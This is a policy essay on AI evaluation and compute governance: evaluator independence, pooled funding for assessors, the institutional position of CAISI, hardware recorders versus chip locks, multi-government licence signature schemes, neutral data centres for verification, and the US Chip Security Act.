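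Evaluators can also depend on a company without taking its money. Most of the best-known groups are non-profits, but they still need access to companies' models and employees who will talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders. Such fear limits what evaluators can find, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

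The letter that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed in September addresses some of these problems. It asks companies to give several groups equal access and control over what they publish, and to use evaluators who disclose their conflicts of interest and take steps to reduce them. The signatories include the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Disclosure would warn readers about a conflict but not remove it. The request for several evaluation groups has better support. If two groups test the same model separately, each checks the other, much like the engineers in Gujarat. This works only if Larkfield cannot choose two lenient groups.

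*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. At a rate of 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI, a company that spends $100 billion would contribute $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and move assessors between companies after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie also worry about assessors who own shares in a company or hope to work there later, conflicts of interest that a common fund would not prevent.

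The proposed fund would start with money from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company that disliked its assessor could threaten to stop paying. The fund would lose a fifth of its income if one of five equal contributors did so. A compulsory fee would remove this threat.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to developers, so that developers could not choose the most lenient auditor. Caroline Siegel Singh, one of its authors, compares the current arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has also endorsed paying auditors from pooled funds.

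The clearinghouse comes closest to the Gujarat system, but companies would opt in to the fees, whereas the Gujarat factories had to accept their auditors. It would also be a federal body, and the federation itself says recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. An official under pressure from the White House could assign a lenient auditor to a favoured company. A public lottery among qualified auditors would make that harder, but it needs enough of them. More than 30 audit firms worked in the Gujarat study each year, while only a handful of groups may be able to test whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons.

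An AI evaluator's work is in one respect easier to re-check than a pollution auditor's. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the evaluator tested. Another laboratory could rerun 200 of the 1,000 requests on the same copy of Wren and compare the answers and scores with the originals. A large difference in how the two laboratories scored the same answers would be hard to dismiss.

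Re-checking the whole evaluation is harder, because the result depends on how skillfully the evaluator attacks the model. An evaluator who reports 9 harmful answers when a second finds 63 may be dishonest or less skilled. Paying both evaluators for agreement could also encourage them to use the same familiar attacks. A better approach would be to pay a bonus for finding a serious weakness that the other evaluator missed but can confirm.

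### A safety body in a commerce department

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, much as Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry. Combining oversight with promotion is common in AI. The British institute is part of a department that promotes technology, and the EU AI Office both enforces the AI Act and encourages companies to use AI.

The history of nuclear regulation supports some separation, but moving CAISI to another department, as some members of Congress have suggested, would be a weak safeguard by itself. After the American split of 1974, the old staff and their attitudes remained, and Carrigan's work suggests that CAISI would face the same political pressure in a new department. It could also lose easy contact with the standards experts at NIST, its parent institute. A protected testing budget would address neglect of testing more directly, and limits on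 who can edit CAISI's findings would do the same for softening of those findings, though nobody has tested either measure as carefully as the Gujarat reforms.

The Gujarat method could also show whether CAISI is biased. Part of CAISI's job is to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules, so critics may suspect it of being harder on Chinese developers than on American ones. A laboratory with no stake in either country's industry could re-run a random fifth of CAISI's tests on both groups of models. Comparing the results would show whether CAISI's errors were larger for one group or consistently favoured one group over the other.

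## Who should hold the switch when hardware both checks and blocks computing?

A test of Wren, the hypothetical model, produces a number, and somebody then decides whether to block Wren's release. Computing hardware can combine checking and blocking. Some proposed devices would only verify what AI chips do by recording it. Others would also enforce rules by stopping the chips unless somebody had approved the work, so nobody would have to impose a penalty.

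*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from an Oxford-led team, examines how countries that distrust each other could verify compliance with an AI agreement. It leaves out most enforcement, such as sanctions and war, but covers hardware locks because building in some enforcement changes what inspectors have to check.

### From the rule to the consequence

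Suppose two countries agree to require a review before anyone trains a model above a certain size. Larkfield, the developer of Wren, has a data centre in one of them.

Under the first arrangement, the two countries fit a recorder to the data centre's network. It saves a full copy of the traffic for Larkfield and sends the verifier only a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from that copy. The code does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if Larkfield altered the copy. Larkfield later takes the copy to a secure site, where software confirms the match and checks the work against the rule. The verifier learns whether Larkfield complied and tells its government, which decides what to do, though Larkfield may have finished training the model by then.

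With a lock, Larkfield has to apply before it starts. Whoever holds the licence key reviews the plan and sends the chips a signed digital licence that lasts, say, a week. If no new licence arrives, the chips slow down. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes one design in which they fall to 1% of normal performance. Intel already uses the basic idea in processors with features that a customer needs a licence to use.

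The lock can prevent a violation that the recorder would only detect. But it takes effect without a compliance finding, a right to reply or an appeal. The chips slow down whenever the key-holder does not sign, whether because it suspects a violation, because its computers have failed or because its government is in a dispute over tariffs.

Some recording systems can also enforce rules. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that encrypts what leaves a data centre with two keys, one from each side. Larkfield could train Wren but could not use it elsewhere until the verifier had finished its checks and released its key. If the results were inconsistent, the verifier could withhold its key while the two sides argued. If the training had cost €500 million, Larkfield would have a strong reason to answer questions quickly, and the verifier would have a powerful bargaining tool. A treaty meant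 to limit the verifier to verification would have to specify when the verifier must release its key.

It is also hard to tell why a chip has stopped requesting licences. AI chips often break down, so it may be faulty, or somebody may have tampered with it. Harack and colleagues suggest that a late request could lead to an inspection. A person would then judge the cause before anyone is accused, although the chip may already have stopped running.

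### Where to keep the key

If Larkfield's own government holds the key, and the verifier can see every licence it issues, the lock works much like a recorder. The government can approve a forbidden training run but cannot hide it. The verifier stays neutral because it has no power over anybody's chips, and no foreign rival has a key to misuse. But the government can leave the agreement and keep all its hardware running, so other penalties would have to deter it from leaving.

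If the verifier holds the key, a country that leaves the agreement may lose the use of its chips. The loss would be worse if the lock were built into the chip, because it would be much harder to replace than one fitted to the cabinet around it. This threat makes a country's promise to stay in the agreement more believable, but it also damages the verifier's neutrality. Suppose an inspector finds a discrepancy that might be a clerical error. A verifier without the key can report it and ask for more records. A verifier with the key also has to decide whether to renew next week's licence, which could look like approval if it renews or an attack if it refuses.

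The danger of misuse is greatest if the verifier is a single government. The American export control order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave other countries a reason to worry about this. A hardware key would give a government similar power over chips that a foreign company had already bought and installed.

Two rivals could each hold the key to the other's chips. Harack and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence, where each side accepts being vulnerable because the other is too. They also mention a hypothetical licence that sets how fast the chips run, which would let a country slow its rival's chips by 5% in a dispute instead of stopping them. This would make retaliation more proportionate, but a government that would never shut down a rival's whole AI industry might well slow the rival's chips by 5% to win a trade dispute.

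### Five key-holders

Several governments could also share control of the licences. Suppose five governments each hold a key to the licences for Larkfield's country. If all five must sign, any one can block a licence. If three signatures are enough, blocking a licence takes three refusals, because two refusals still leave three governments to sign. With *n* key-holders and *k* required signatures, blocking a licence takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals.

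Requiring more signatures makes it harder to approve a violation but easier to block legitimate work. To see how much, suppose each government has a 5% chance of failing to sign a licence for legitimate work, perhaps because of a technical fault or an unrelated quarrel. Suppose it also has a 30% chance of signing a licence for a violation, out of carelessness or friendship. If the governments act independently, the results are:

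| Signatures needed | Refusals that block | Chance of blocking legitimate work | Chance of licensing a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 23% | 0.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.1% | 16% |

With weekly licences, the unanimous system would leave a law-abiding country without one for about 12 weeks a year. Under the three-signature rule, the country would go without a licence for about one week every 17 years, but roughly one forbidden project in six would get a licence.

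Allied governments do not act independently, which changes how the signature rules compare. If three of the five key holders belong to one alliance, a three-signature rule lets that alliance approve or block any licence, and the other two keys have no effect. Under a four-signature rule, the alliance needs at least one outsider to approve a licence, and the two outsiders can block it by both refusing to sign. Negotiators would therefore have to settle who gets the keys before choosing how many signatures to require.

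In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) urge caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If a licence needs all five signatures, one government can enforce alone by refusing to sign. The three-signature rule follows their advice better. It is also less vulnerable to physical attack. Harack and colleagues point out that if every key is necessary, destroying one of the five places that store them would end all future licences.

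How much a country loses by leaving the agreement depends on its allies. If Larkfield's country holds one of the five keys and three signatures suffice, it could leave and keep computing with the help of two allies. Under the unanimous rule, any government that stayed could stop it from computing.

The treaty also has to say what happens when the key-holders cannot agree. In an ordinary licence system, a deadlock stops the chips. If the treaty instead required the key-holders to renew licences automatically unless three of them objected, a deadlock would leave the chips running. UN Security Council sanctions work more like the second system, because a single veto can block them. Governments with large AI industries would probably insist on something similar.

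None of these arrangements requires the verifier to hold a key. It could publish its findings and leave the governments to decide whether to sign. This would better protect its neutrality, but the governments could ignore its findings. If key-holders had to publish their reasons for every refusal, readers could at least see whether they were relying on the verifier's evidence.

### A building that neither side controls

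The recorder creates a different problem, because somebody has to check the recordings. Larkfield's copy may contain Wren itself and the methods used to train it, and the verifier's tests may be secret too. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who saw the tests in advance could train its model to pass them. Larkfield and the verifier would therefore each fear exposing their secrets if the check took place in the other's country.

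Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre, preferably in a country not strongly aligned with either side. Both sides would inspect its hardware and monitor the building, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each might keep the right to wipe the computers' memory if somebody attacked the site. Building several centres in different countries would keep any one host from demanding concessions by threatening to close its centre.

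Software would compare the recordings with the codes, run the tests and release only the results. If it found something odd, the two sides could call in a human assessor. Nobody can wipe a person's memory afterwards, so Harack and colleagues suggest letting the assessor send out only a single yes or no for each judgement. At the extreme, assessors might have to live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

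Somebody has to run the neutral data centre, including its guards, repairs and computer security, so the verifier would probably take on an operational role even if it never touched a developer's model. Whether it can avoid this depends on what the agreement covers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Those measures don't need a neutral data centre, and neither do whistleblower programmes or staff interviews. But one way to check what the chips computed is to re-run a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust, and they call such computers "a tall order".

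Existing technology may be enough when the secrets are less sensitive. The non-profit OpenMined, the British AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how several organisations can inspect a piece of code together and run it on private data without showing one another the data. The demonstration relied on security features like those already built into some AI chips. Harack thinks these features are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not count on them if the United States or China tried hard to break them. Mathematical proofs that reveal only whether a rule was kept might one day replace the neutral data centre, but they currently need far too much computing power.

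An agreement on the number and location of chips does not need the operational role, but one on what the chips compute probably does if countries use them for secret work. This role is less troubling than repairing safeguards, because the centre's staff would not be testing their own repairs. They would still have a reason to hide a leak, since admitting it might close the centre, but monitoring by both sides would make a leak harder to hide.

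Harack and colleagues say construction could plausibly start now, but they know of no public solution to some of the security problems. A centre built only for checks could be small and largely cut off from outside networks, which should make it easier to protect.

### Moving AI development into the neutral data centre

Countries could go further and use neutral data centres to train and run their AI models. Harack and colleagues see several advantages. Checks could take place in the same building, so nobody would have to move sensitive files. Inspectors would trust the site more than one run by the country they were inspecting, and would have fewer sites to watch. A country that left the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed there. Rivals could move their chips gradually and in equal steps, so neither took a much bigger risk than the other.

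Hosting AI training at a centre would be a very different job from running checks there. Larkfield can keep training models when a centre that only runs checks closes, at least until the next inspection is due. But if Larkfield trains its models at the centre, whoever controls the doors and the electricity can stop the work without a digital key. The operator would also have to divide computing time among users, and might hesitate to report a violation by the largest one.

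Harack and colleagues argue that a centre used only for checks would give its host country little diplomatic or military power. A site holding a third of another country's AI chips would give its host much more. That proposal begins to resemble the Baruch Plan's international ownership of nuclear plants, although countries could keep most of their chips at home. A treaty that needs a neutral place for confidential checks can create one without moving AI development there.

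### The American chip bill

The United States is close to requiring location checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman became the last lawmaker who had to agree to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but has not yet passed this one.

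*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is the text that a Republican congressman offered for the House version in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of verifying whether exported AI chips had gone illegally to a forbidden destination, such as a country under an American arms embargo. The department could choose inspections, declarations by a trusted company or electronic location checks. In a location check, a trusted computer sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby.

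Suppose a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia can no longer confirm its location. The company would have some time to repair the fault, and the department's rules might then require it to report the problem. The department could investigate and impose penalties under existing export law. The chip would keep working throughout. The department would both verify and enforce, but it would act against people and companies instead of switching off the hardware.

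Supporters rely heavily on this distinction. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, and that companies would keep the location data unless they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. The June text is weaker on both points. It says that nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch, which does not forbid one. It also lets the department verify chip locations itself and keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it.

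A chip's location check could become part of a system for disabling the chip. Ansari describes proposals for "region locking", in which a chip stops working unless it can confirm that it is in a permitted location. A clear ban on adding region locking later would reassure foreign buyers more than the present wording does.

The bill could also help a future treaty. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the department should have to keep the record of chips, because treaty inspectors could use it. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise ones, which would make it easier to move smuggled chips before inspectors arrived. Both points are sensible, but the June text does not apply to chips inside the United States, so China could not use the record to check American compliance.

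The industry's technical objections have weakened. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which the chipmaker Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can track the chips for government audits.

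### Prototypes and treaty proposals

Tools for blocking computing are much further from use than tools for checking it. Ansari rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI and finds that physical inspections are ready now and location checks by software should be ready soon. Off-switches built into chips still need research, and nobody has built a prototype of a system in which several governments must approve a training run. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls on computing, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread.

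Recorders could arrive sooner because they do not have to be inside the chip. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install external devices after as little as several months of focused work, though large-scale use needs more research. They think countries cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. So governments will probably be able to record computing before they can reliably block it, which gives them some time to agree on who should hold the keys.

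International proposals, which Ansari describes as still conceptual or in early negotiation, divide the work differently. Belfield's plan would have an international agency do the monitoring, while the countries that make advanced chips would be responsible for withholding them. James Petrie and colleagues would require all or most of a group of governments to approve the licences that keep chips running. Another proposal, which Ansari calls a "Global Compute Pause Button", includes chips that stop automatically after a fixed amount of computing. Those chips would both measure computing and enforce the limit, and the political argument would be over who set the limit and who could raise it.

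Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable, but they think one is most useful when three or more countries have to follow a complicated procedure together. Two countries could inspect each other directly, as the United States and Russia did under New START, and share only the neutral data centre. With five key-holders, an office would have to receive applications, collect signatures and record refusals, and it could be separate from the office that inspects the chips.
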